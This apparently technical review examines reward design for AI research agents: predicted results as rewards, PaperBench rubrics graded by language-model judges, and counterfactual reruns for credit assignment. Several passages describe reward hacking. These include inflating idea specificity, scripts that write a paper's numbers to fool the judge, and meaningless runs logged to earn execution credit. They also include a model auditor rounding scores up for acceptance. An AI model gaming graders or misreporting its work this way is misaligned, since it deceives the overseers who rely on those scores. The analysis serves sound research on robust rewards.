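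Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs about language models, with five voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the fine-tuned system on 29. Taking the best expert on each topic gave 27 correct, though these experts were chosen with hindsight. The system's lead of seven pairs over the majority is small, and its accuracy was only 64.4%.

The biggest worry with published ideas is that the model has already seen the results. Wen and colleagues took several precautions:

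- At least one idea in every test pair appeared after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's cutoff date.
- The system could retrieve only papers from before that date.
- The instructions for summarizing ideas forbade any mention of results.

Papers usually report that their new method wins, so a model could also do well by picking the newer idea. Accuracy differed little between test pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where it didn't.

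The strictest test used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and baselines. Other researchers had implemented the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system predicted 21 of the results correctly (63.6%). With so few pairs, the standard error is about eight points, so this is weak evidence that the system does better than chance on unpublished ideas.

### A filter or a reward

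All the agents above use predictions as a filter. A wrong prediction may waste a run or discard a good program, but the agent's submission still gets its score from a real run.

Using the prediction as the reward would save much more. In the example run of 12,800 attempts, executing each attempt 20 times, at 196 seconds per execution, costs $96,000 in total. Replacing every execution with a prediction at 1% of the cost would reduce this to about $960. But as with the architecture surrogates, the policy would learn to produce whatever the predictor overrates.

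The predictor of research ideas already has biases that a policy could exploit. Wen and colleagues tested 289 features of ideas suggested by a language model. When the more specialized idea was better, the system was right 80.6% of the time, and when it was worse, 62.0%. If specialized ideas are really better half the time, the system prefers them in up to

$$0.5 \times 0.806 + 0.5 \times 0.380 = 59.3\%$$

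of comparisons. (The true figure may be lower because some errors are inconsistent answers.) A policy rewarded for winning these comparisons would learn to make its ideas sound more specialized, even if that didn't improve them. On a task like the December 2021 one, where DeepSeek ranked only 38.7% of pairs correctly, the reward would usually favor the worse program.

A more accurate MLE-World wouldn't solve the problem either, because it predicts the validation score that the program prints. If a program tests its model on the training data, that score is inflated, and a perfect prediction would reproduce it. Ko and colleagues instruct MLE-World to report no validation score in such cases, but it would have to detect every one.

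There is no direct evidence yet on how badly training a policy on predicted results would go. Wen et al. and Zheng et al. both suggest using their predictors as reward models, but neither group trained a policy that way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) makes the same suggestion after finding that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading models at comparing ideas. It acknowledges that its experiments don't yet show how well the predictor works even for shortlisting ideas. The closest evidence is from architecture search, where controllers trained on inaccurate shared-weight scores did little better than random search.

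It is possible to use predictions in a reward without this bias by running a random share $\epsilon$ of the programs. If $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward and $r$ the real one, the policy receives $\hat{r}$ for a program that doesn't run and

$$\hat{r} + \frac{r - \hat{r}}{\epsilon}$$

for one that does. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a program with a predicted score of 0.70 and a real score of 0.60 earns 0.70 nine times out of ten and −0.30 otherwise, which averages 0.60. The reward is correct on average however bad the predictor is, but large prediction errors make it very noisy. None of these papers tests this approach.

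### Are predictions worse for unusual methods?

A predictor that learns from past experiments should make more mistakes on methods unlike those it has seen, and the evidence mostly supports this. MLE-World's accuracy on terminal output fell from 77.9% to 53.3% on three tasks that were not in its training data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no special training, was slightly better at predicting the type of error on those tasks. In Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.1 was right 62.0% of the time for traditional methods and 57.7% for modern ones. But new tasks and modern methods aren't the same as unusual methods, and none of these papers measures how accuracy changes as a program becomes less like the training examples.

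Ko and colleagues add a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted score, which gives programs with less certain predictions a better chance of being run. In an eight-hour test, using this bonus when improving working programs raised the share of competitors beaten from 38.6% to 45.4%, though with standard errors of 2.4 to 3.5 points. The bonus works for a filter because a real run then shows whether the uncertain program was good. If the same bonus were part of a reward without real runs, the policy could earn it by writing programs whose results the predictor is unsure about.

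## Rubrics that give partial credit for replicating papers

A rubric splits a piece of research into many small requirements and gives credit for each one the work appears to meet. The print statements in Yang and colleagues' training and the medal thresholds in SandMLE are short lists of this kind. A rubric can have hundreds of requirements and can cover work that doesn't end in a single score, such as replicating a paper.

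### Twenty papers and 8,316 requirements

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has the most detailed rubrics of this kind. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from ICML 2024, a large machine learning conference, and worked with an author of each to list what a full replication requires. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications, but not the list. It has to write all the code itself and may not look at the authors' code. The researchers searched the logs for forbidden sources, reviewed the results manually, and set the scores to zero for the 10 of 646 runs where they found any.

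The agent must submit a script that runs all the experiments. After the attempt, the researchers copy the submission to a fresh machine with one A10 GPU and run the script there for up to 12 hours, so result files left over from the attempt don't count.

Each rubric is a tree. The root is the replication of the whole paper, the branches are its contributions, and each leaf is one requirement that a grader marks as pass or fail. Starace and colleagues kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. Every node has a weight relative to its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

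$$s_{parent} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

There are three types of leaf:

| Leaf type | Requirement | Evidence besides documentation | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement something correctly | Source code, script | 3,674 |
| Execution | That step ran when the script ran | Source code, script, log | 4,076 |
| Result match | The new results agree with the paper's | Script, log, output files | 566 |

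Result leaves alone would be enough in principle, since replication means matching the results. Starace and colleagues added the other two types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

Only 7% of the leaves concern results, but their share of the weight may be different, because splitting a branch into more leaves doesn't change the branch's weight. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-4o scored 7.7% on the code leaves, almost nothing on the others, and 4.1% overall, so code leaves seem to carry about half of the total weight. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives about three fifths.

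### A small tree by hand

Suppose a paper claims that a pretrained language model beats word counts on the pizza task, and that the hour of posting barely matters. An invented rubric for it could look like this, with weights in brackets:

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (3) | Fine-tune the language model (1) | Code | 15% |
| | Fit the word-count model (1) | Code | 15% |
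| | Train and test both (1) | Execution | 15% |
| | The language model scores higher (1) | Result | 15% |
| Hour of posting (2) | Add the hour as an input (2) | Code | 20% |
| | Train and test with and without it (1) | Execution | 10% |
| | The score barely changes (1) | Result | 10% |

One agent writes all the code, and it looks right, but the agent never runs it and submits no script. The first branch scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.50, the second scores (2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.50, and the root scores (3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.50)/5 = 0.50.

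Another agent replicates the main comparison in full but skips the second branch, so it scores (3 × 1 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.60. Confirming the paper's main claim therefore earns only 0.10 more than submitting code that may not work.

### The judge

Grading one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use a language model as the judge. For each leaf of the rubric, the model reads the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files, then grades the requirement pass or fail.

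PaperBench tested AI judges on human-graded partial replications of five papers. It scored the judges by F1, which is high only if a judge rarely passes bad work and rarely fails good work. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random grading. The larger o1 reached 0.84 at more than 12 times the cost.

As a judge, o3-mini had an F1 of 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves. Checking a number against a table is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is correct. Agents earn most of their credit on the code leaves, where the judge is least reliable.

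Result leaves have a different weakness, because the judge grades them without seeing the source code. If the agent's script calls a program that writes the paper's numbers to a file, the judge sees a new file with matching numbers. The judge could notice this while grading the code leaves, but failing those wouldn't remove the credit for the results. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes and suggest testing judges on deliberately deceptive submissions.

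### Grading only the code

PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper code-only version, skips the final run. It needs no GPU and cuts the cost of grading by about 85%.

The agent built on o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. It scored 43.3% on the full benchmark's code leaves, so its lower overall score comes from the leaves that Code-Dev omits.

For o1, the correlation between the code score and the full score was 0.48, so the code score accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the full score. This is weak support for using the code score as a reward. The correlation also seems to pool attempts at different papers, whereas GRPO would compare attempts at the same paper, and nobody has reported how well the code score ranks those.

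The final runs on the full benchmark didn't take much computing either. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, under a cap of 12 hours. Some replications are quick, but an average this low suggests that most scripts crashed early or covered only a small part of their papers' experiments.

### Scores since 2025

In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. When Starace and colleagues stopped the agents from ending early and told them to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. People with or studying for machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each, and o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. The average scores by leaf type were:

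| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, working step by step | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

o1 got about a quarter of the available credit without matching any results. Even the best human attempts matched few.

These models are now old. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports full-benchmark averages of 29.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.7% for the open model GLM-5 in the better of the agent programs it tried. GLM-5 scored about 11 points lower in simpler programs. The top score therefore rose by roughly nine points in a year, although the judge and time limits may have differed. Stronger models have come out since.

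Scores on the code-only version have risen much faster. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, just ahead of 73.5% for an earlier system. It also reports a 53.9-point gain over a basic Claude agent, but that agent's scores on individual papers are the ones Starace and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full benchmark. Much of the gain therefore comes from using a newer model on an easier test.

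The earlier system, *DeepCode* (2025), has a similar problem. It claims to surpass human experts, whose score it gives as 72.4%, but that score covers only the rubric's code leaves. The same experts scored 8.9% on the results leaves, which an agent that only writes code doesn't attempt.

### Rewarding plans that nobody runs

Training on a benchmark like this would take a lot of computing. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a replication agent trained with reinforcement learning. In the paper's tests, each agent gets 60 minutes on one GPU per paper, and a judge scores the result against a rubric. If training used the same limit, the example run of 12,800 attempts would take up to 12,800 GPU-hours, or $88,000 at the H100 price, excluding grading.

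Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, avoided running experiments by training a model to write research plans that nobody carries out. The model reads a research goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words, which a grader checks against a rubric.

PaperBench's rubrics took weeks of work per paper, so Goel and colleagues generated theirs automatically:

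1. Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and picks out up to three insights.
2. For each insight, it writes a research goal, 15 requirements that a good plan must meet, and a reference plan based on what the paper did. The requirements may not include results that nobody could have predicted.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 keeps the ten best requirements for each goal and selects the best goal from each paper.

This produced 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers, and the researchers built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in several sciences.

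The policy was Qwen3-30B, and a frozen copy of the same model did the grading. Judging a plan is easier than writing one if the judge has the rubric and the reference plan, which the policy never sees. For each requirement, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort. A requirement counts only if the list is empty. The reward is

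$$r = \frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{requirements in the rubric}} - \text{format penalty}$$

where the penalty applies to plans that are too long or lack the right tags. Early experiments without a length limit had produced much longer plans, since a longer plan has more chances to meet each requirement.

Twenty-five experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training. The comparison covered 100 machine learning goals, with three experts per goal, and took 225 hours of work. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3 before training. They also judged 84% of the automatically written requirements to be necessary for a good plan.

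The trained model won 73% of comparisons on which plan would lead to better results, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. So training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. These percentages reflect opinions of the plans, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody ran the experiments to test them.

Three language models evaluated the plans for the other sciences. A model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals, and it outperformed the model trained on preprints on the preprints themselves. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy learned what makes a good plan in general, but it could equally have learned what language models score highly. The majority vote of the three models agreed only modestly with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

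One of their ablations also raises doubts about what the score measures. On validation goals, Claude judged that the reference plans, which summarize approaches that worked well enough to publish, met 24.1% of requirements, while a 4-billion-parameter policy met 29.7% after training. Goel and colleagues attribute the reference plans' lower score to vague summaries, which is plausible, but it means that a well-written plan can score higher than an idea that works.

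### Ten grades and one advantage

A rubric with ten requirements allows 11 different rewards instead of two, so attempts in a GRPO group tie less often. The grader also identifies which requirements a plan failed to meet, which is the information needed to assign credit.

The standard update adds up the grades and gives every word of the plan the same advantage, so it doesn't use the information in the individual grades. If a plan meets nine requirements and fails the tenth because of one wasteful experiment, its reward of 0.9 probably reinforces the wasteful experiment too. Goel and colleagues suggest that better algorithms could learn from the grader's comments as well as the total.

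*PaperGym* (2026) uses each rubric twice. A teacher model first writes plans with the rubric in view, and the policy learns to imitate the teacher. The rubric then serves as the GRPO reward. Imitation can give a separate signal for each word, but it depends on the teacher using the rubric well.

### When the score rises and the work doesn't

Goel and colleagues had Claude grade the same plans during training as a check on Qwen, the weaker grader. Both graders' scores rose at first, but after about 120 updates Qwen's kept rising and Claude's no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated Qwen's scores. Qwen's scores for cost and effort improved steadily while Claude's declined, and the experts' feasibility ratings agree with Claude's scores. The researchers kept the version from update 100.

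Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using questions about medicine and science. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They kept a reference panel of three frontier models out of training.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly accepted 10%. Of the criteria that the grader counted as newly satisfied by the policy, the panel unanimously rejected 39% at the first check, rising later to 65%. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

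A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers that training will produce. Random grading errors partly cancel when a rubric has hundreds of leaves. But if a judge accepts one kind of empty function as a working implementation, it will probably do so on every leaf, so a policy that learns to write such functions can gain credit across the rubric. PaperBench measured its judge's F1 of 0.83 on submissions that nobody had optimized against the judge.

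The wrongly accepted answers fell into three groups of similar size. Some met only part of a requirement, some left the required point unstated, and some covered the right topic without making the specific claim. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

Better grading didn't fix the rubrics themselves. On medical questions, panel members who graded with the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong grader for 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85 and their conciseness by 2.91.

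The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much easier to list everything an answer should contain than every way it could be wrong. The leaves that Starace and colleagues quote as examples also require something to be present. A replication could meet all of these requirements even if the agent had used the test data to choose its settings.

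This reversal doesn't happen in every setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also finds it in medical consultations, where the trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained one. But its two judges disagreed about science, and both preferred the trained policy for dialogue and writing. Goel and colleagues' experts saw no drop in overall quality, but the plans they judged had a strict length limit and came from a run that had stopped early.

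### Checking the grader during training

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the score from a better grader stops rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical version, in which a stronger judge from another model family regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps. The method tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. A laboratory that trains the strongest model has no stronger model to use as the judge, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts instead.

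Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other grader. The policy writes answers $o$ to question $x$ with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, and the researchers then compare how probable those answers are without the rubric and with it:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)\right]$$

averaged per token. A value near zero means that the policy already answers as if it had read the rubric. Within each run, $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it, while the weak grader's own score never indicated when to stop. However, these were single answers, each setting had only one training run, and a rubric with missing requirements would mislead $\Delta$ as well.

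Another remedy is to have the grader list its findings and use a fixed rule to turn them into a score. Goel and colleagues' list of broken guidelines and PaperBench's pass-or-fail leaves both work this way. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) recommends this approach after describing a language model that audited research records. In 22 of 23 cases, the model correctly flagged a planted flaw as critical but didn't lower the score as far as its rules required. In 17 of 23, it rounded the overall score up just enough for acceptance.

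The rubric can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's mistakes to revise the criteria and their weights, while keeping the original requirements. This could close loopholes as they appear, but the reward changes from one update to the next, so a rising score no longer proves that the policy has improved.

### Credit for the paper's own route

A rubric based on a paper rewards an agent for doing what the paper did. One PaperBench leaf requires an encoder network to rescale a reward and sort it into exactly 32 bins. An agent that got the same results with 64 bins, or with none, would fail it. That is reasonable in a test of replication, but using the same rubric to reward research would penalize an agent for finding a simpler method.

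Goel and colleagues' rubrics have the same problem in a milder form. In one published example, the goal is to improve the documentation of software tools for language models. One rubric item requires the method to avoid overfitting by comparing successive versions of the documentation and deciding when to stop. The goal doesn't mention this, and a plan could avoid overfitting some other way. If several valid approaches exist, the policy gets full credit only for the published one.

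Rubric writers can allow for alternative methods. For *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark of 93 replication tasks from fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, experts identified valid alternatives before they wrote each rubric. However, experts can only allow for alternatives they think of, and the work is slow. They took about ten hours to build and check each task, including its software and rubric.

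### Weights for importance, not difficulty

Starace and colleagues weight each part by its importance to the paper, regardless of its difficulty. This is sensible for an evaluation, but an agent with limited time will get more reward from easy leaves.

In the pizza tree, suppose an agent has time either to write all the code without running it, or to write and run only the main comparison. The first option always earns 0.50. The second earns 0.60 if the run succeeds and 0.30 if it fails. With probability of success $p$, running is the better choice only if

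$$0.30 + 0.30\,p > 0.50$$

which requires $p$ to be above 67%. A policy that is still learning to run experiments will rarely be that reliable, so training would push it towards writing more code and running less, and it would get less practice at the skill it lacks.

Partial scores can also be well above zero when complete replications are rare. *PRBench* (2026), a set of 30 physics replications, reports a best score of 34% and no complete replication by any agent.

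### Counting code only if it runs

One remedy is to give credit for a code leaf only if the matching execution leaf passes. In the pizza tree, the submission that nobody ran would drop from 0.50 to 0, while the full replication of the main comparison would stay at 0.60. On PaperBench, o1's execution score suggests that about 4.5% of its code, by rubric weight, also ran. If so, its overall score would fall from 24.4% to below 5%.

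That would be a more accurate score but a sparser reward. If one attempt in 20 gets the main comparison to run, a group of eight has a 66% chance of containing no success. If failed attempts earn nothing, such a group provides no training signal for GRPO.

A compromise is to give code that hasn't run a fraction $g$ of its normal credit. Running the main comparison then pays if

$$p > \frac{0.20\,g}{0.60 - 0.30\,g}$$

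| Credit for code that hasn't run | Chance of success at which running pays |
|---|---|
| Full | 67% |
| Half | 22% |
| One fifth | 7% |
| None | Any |

With one fifth, even a fairly unreliable policy has a reason to run its experiments, and failed attempts can still earn different rewards.

GRPO partly undoes the effect of reducing credit for code that isn't run. In a group where nothing runs, the reduced rewards might be 0.06, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.10 instead of 0.30, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1 in both cases. Until some attempts in the group succeed, the policy learns to write more code that it doesn't run, as strongly as it did before the reduction. Leaving out the division would keep the advantages in proportion to the reduced credit.

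PaperBench would also need changes to support such a gate. Its rubrics list earlier steps before later ones but don't record which code leaf an execution leaf depends on. Starace and colleagues suggest adding these links.

The gate would also give an agent more reason to game the execution leaves. It could train a model for ten steps, record a meaningless score and get credit for both the run and the code. Requiring a matching result would prevent this, but then correct code would earn nothing if the result failed to replicate because of, for example, an unlucky random seed.

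*PAPERBENCHX* comes close to testing the idea, because it gives credit only for evidence produced by a clean rerun of the submission. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59.1%, but it scored above 90% on only 13 of the 93 tasks. Agents often built and ran a reasonable model but then failed to show that it supported the paper's claim. So requiring execution removes credit for code that never ran, but a policy could still earn more than half the reward without completing most of its replications.

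Gating also removes the savings of the code-only version, because every submission needs a final run. At 5.5 minutes each, 12,800 final runs would take about 1,170 GPU-hours, or $8,000 at the H100 price. If the policy learned to run full experiments and used all 12 hours, the same number of runs would cost over $1 million.

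## Rerunning an experiment to find which decision mattered

A rubric shows which parts of a project succeeded, but not which decisions caused the final result. One way to find out is a counterfactual rerun, which means going back to a decision, changing it, and running the rest of the project again.

The training system saves the state just before the decision, including the agent's files, installed packages, trained models and conversation history. It then continues from that state $n$ times with the agent's decision $a$ and $n$ times with an alternative $b$. The difference between the mean rewards estimates how much better $a$ was:

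$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{(a)} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{(b)}$$

If rewards after the same decision vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of this estimate is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is one point and the true effect of the agent's decision is also one point. With one run on each side, the standard error is 1.41 points, and the worse option comes out ahead 24% of the time. With eight runs a side, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, so the true effect equals two standard errors, but the estimate will still fall below that level half the time. Detecting the effect in 80% of cases takes about 16 runs a side, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many.

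Doing this for every decision would cost far more than the attempt itself. In a 20-step attempt, 16 continuations from each step take 3,360 executions, because a continuation runs about half of the steps on average. At 196 seconds per execution, that is 183 machine-hours, or $1,260 at the H100 price, compared with $7.50 for the attempt. Training can work with much noisier estimates, because errors in the credit for single decisions partly cancel over thousands of attempts.

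### Two changes that work better together

Suppose an agent makes three changes to its pizza program. Change A switches to a larger model, B lowers the learning rate, and C adds the hour of posting. The larger model needs the lower learning rate to train well, so A and B together gain more than the sum of their separate gains:

| Changes | Gain over the baseline, in points |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 1 |
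| C | 0 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 1 |
| All three | 6 |

The usual ablation in a machine learning paper removes one change at a time from the final version. Removing A reduces the gain from 6 points to 1, so A gets a credit of 5. Removing B reduces it to 2, so B gets 4. These credits add up to 9, more than the total gain of 6, because both changes get credit for the benefit of combining them. Adding each change to the baseline by itself gives A a credit of 2 and B a credit of 1, which leaves the other 3 points unassigned.

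Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a change's gain over every order in which the agent could have made the changes. A adds 2 if it comes before B and 5 if it comes after, so it gets 3.5. B adds 1 if it comes before A and 4 if it comes after, so it gets 2.5. C gets 0. The credits now add up to 6.

This requires results for all eight combinations, counting the baseline. With 10 changes there are 1,024 combinations, and with 20 there are over a million. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which uses reruns to explain why language-model agents fail, therefore estimates Shapley values by random sampling within a fixed budget.

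With three changes, testing every combination can take fewer runs than removing one change at a time and still give a smaller standard error, because each Shapley value averages several comparisons. When $\sigma$ is 1, three runs of each combination, or 24 in total, give a standard error of 0.43 points. Removing one change at a time, with eight runs of each version, takes 32 runs and gives a standard error of 0.5 points.

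### Counterfactuals in StarCraft

The idea of crediting an action by comparing it with an alternative is older than language-model agents. For a team of agents that share one reward, researchers in the early 2000s proposed difference rewards:

$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a))$$

$s$ is the state, $\mathbf{u}$ is the actions of the whole team, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the actions of everyone except agent $a$, and $c^a$ is a default action for that agent. Computing each agent's reward requires a separate extra simulation, and the right default action is often unclear.

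Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems with a method called COMA. They trained a critic, a network $Q$ that predicts the return from any combination of actions. COMA compares an agent's action with the average of everything that agent might have done, while the others' actions stay the same:

$$A^a = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\,Q(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u'))$$

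where $\tau^a$ is what agent $a$ has seen and done so far. In battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better on average than other methods that train several agents with critics.

One could treat a research agent's successive decisions as a team in the same way, but keeping the later decisions fixed doesn't always make sense. If the agent hadn't switched to a language model, it couldn't have tuned that model's learning rate two steps later. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a related problem in teams of language-model agents, where removing one agent's action changes what later agents read and can bias the comparison. The critic would also need to learn from many finished research projects, which are expensive.

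### Repeated continuations in maths problems

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used real continuations instead of a critic. Their models solved maths problems in several steps of reasoning. From each intermediate state $s_t$, the current policy wrote $K$ new endings, usually nine, and their average reward $\hat{V}(s_t)$ estimated how promising the state was. A step's advantage is the change in this value:

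$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

Suppose an agent decides on A, B and C in that order, and its policy normally makes each change half the time. Before any decision, the expected gain is (0 + 1 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2.25. It rises to (2 + 6)/2 = 4 once the agent has made change A, and to 6 after B. Each decision's credit is the change in expected gain, so A gets 1.75, B gets 2 and C gets 0. These credits add up to 3.75, the amount by which the attempt beat the policy's average. Unlike Shapley values, they depend on what the policy would probably have done anyway, as the advantage in the policy-gradient formula should.

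Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of solving the problem. They also found that, for most of training, PPO's value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, while the continuations usually identified it.

The extra continuations made each update up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates because it assigned credit better. It reached PPO's best accuracy in two thirds of the time on the larger model and a third of the time on the smaller one.

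This tradeoff would be much worse for a research agent. In a maths problem, a continuation is only more text, and the system restores a state by giving the model the text so far. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that even this may not exactly replay the original computation. A research agent's continuations have to run experiments. Nine continuations from each of 20 steps take 1,890 executions, which would raise the execution cost of the example run from $96,000 to about $9 million. If most research decisions matter as little as most reasoning steps, nearly all of that money would go to steps that made no difference.

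### Ablation paths

When two finished programs differ in many ways, researchers can test the differences without rerunning the agent. *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation* (Fawcett and Hoos, 2016) did this for programs that solve logic, optimization and planning problems. An automatic tuner had changed 20 to 35 settings in each case, and Fawcett and Hoos wanted to know which changes had made the program faster.

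Their method starts from the default settings. It tries each of the tuner's changes separately, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats this with the remaining changes until it reaches the tuned version. On the pizza program, it would add A for a gain of 2, then B for a gain of 4, then C for no gain. The credits add up to 6, but B gets twice as much as A, even though A produces a larger gain than B both when added alone and when added last.

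With $p$ differences, a path needs up to $p(p+1)/2$ configurations. In an example from Fawcett and Hoos, testing 25 settings on 1,000 problems takes 325,000 runs, or 112 days of processor time at 30 seconds per run. They reduced the processor time by racing, which drops a candidate as soon as a statistical test shows it is worse than another. For one solver, racing cut the time from 32 processor-days to 4.6.

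In all five cases studied, at most four settings accounted for over 95% of the improvement. In one logic solver, one of 21 settings accounted for 99.92%. The scoring probably exaggerates these shares, because each failure counted as ten times the time limit, so any setting that prevented failures would dominate. Still, if only a few of a research agent's decisions matter, a rough search could find them and careful reruns could then measure their effects.

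*Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates* (Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues, 2017) computes the path from predictions instead of runs. The predictions come from a model fitted to the results of the thousands of configurations a tuner has already tested. This was 33 to 14,727 times faster than racing, not counting the time to collect the data and fit the model. AutoML's *Ablation Paths* describes a similar tool for the settings of machine learning models.

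Across six test cases, a full set of real runs identified eight important changes. Racing and the surrogate each found five of them, but the surrogate also flagged nine unimportant changes, while racing flagged only three. In one case the surrogate missed that two settings worked together, like A and B, and changed only one of them.

### Branching an agent's trajectory

More recently, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied continuations to language-model agents that use tools. Its method, Tree-GRPO, runs several complete attempts at a task, picks random steps in each, and branches into a new continuation from each of those steps. A branch reuses everything before it, so on average it takes half as much computation as a new attempt. Two full attempts with two branches each give six attempts for the computation of four.

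Tree-GRPO computes each attempt's advantage relative to its own tree and relative to all the trees, and adds the two. The comparison within a tree helps with credit assignment. If two branches split at step 10 and earn 0.60 and 0.80, their advantages within the tree are −1 and +1. Both branches share steps 1 to 9, so the updates to those steps roughly cancel, and the comparison mainly affects the steps after the split.

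On questions that required several web-style searches, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 31.8% correctly after training with ordinary GRPO and 36.8% after Tree-GRPO with the same budget. Comparing attempts only across trees gave 33.8%, so about three of the five percentage points came from also comparing branches within a tree. Training collapsed when it used only the within-tree comparison, which was too noisy with three attempts per tree.

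The saving also depends on where the slow steps are. If an agent spends nine quick steps reading files and one slow step training a model, a branch that reuses only the quick steps takes almost as long as a new attempt.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, came closer to the definition of a counterfactual rerun. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs in real software, with a reward of 1 if the final code passed hidden tests and 0 otherwise. For each attempt, the system picks up to four steps at which the policy was uncertain, with a preference for steps that edit files. It restores the state before each one, samples a different action, and lets the policy finish from there. The advantage of the original action is

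$$\hat{A}_t = R(\text{original}) - R(\text{rerun})$$

All other steps get the ordinary advantage relative to the group's average reward.

With one run on each side, the advantage can only be −1, 0 or 1, so each estimate is very noisy. But over 24,000 attempts, the noise averaged out enough for the estimates to help. The trained model fixed 41.7% of bugs on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, compared with 36.4% after GRPO with the same number of attempts. The reruns raised the total from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. GRPO reached only 36.7% when it was also given 321 GPU-hours, so using the extra computing for reruns helped much more than using it for more attempts.

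This method also changes the size of the credit. The ordinary advantage compares an action with the policy's average, which includes that same action, while the rerun always uses a different one. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi$ and the reruns sample the other actions in their usual proportions, then

$$Q(a) - V = (1-\pi)\left(Q(a) - Q_{other}\right)$$

When the policy gives an action a 90% probability, the rerun gives on average ten times the ordinary advantage. Li and colleagues skip steps where the policy is nearly certain, which avoids the most extreme cases.

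Their reruns were practical because they took little compute and gave consistent results. The whole training run used about 48 GPU-seconds per attempt, including the reruns, whereas the 20 executions in our example take 65 minutes. To ensure consistency, they filtered out tasks whose results varied over three reruns. Most machine learning experiments would fail a strict version of that test, because the score changes with the random seed. *TrajEvolve* (2026), which replays trajectories to check whether each step was necessary, also requires that the same actions always lead to the same state.

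### Reruns of machine learning experiments

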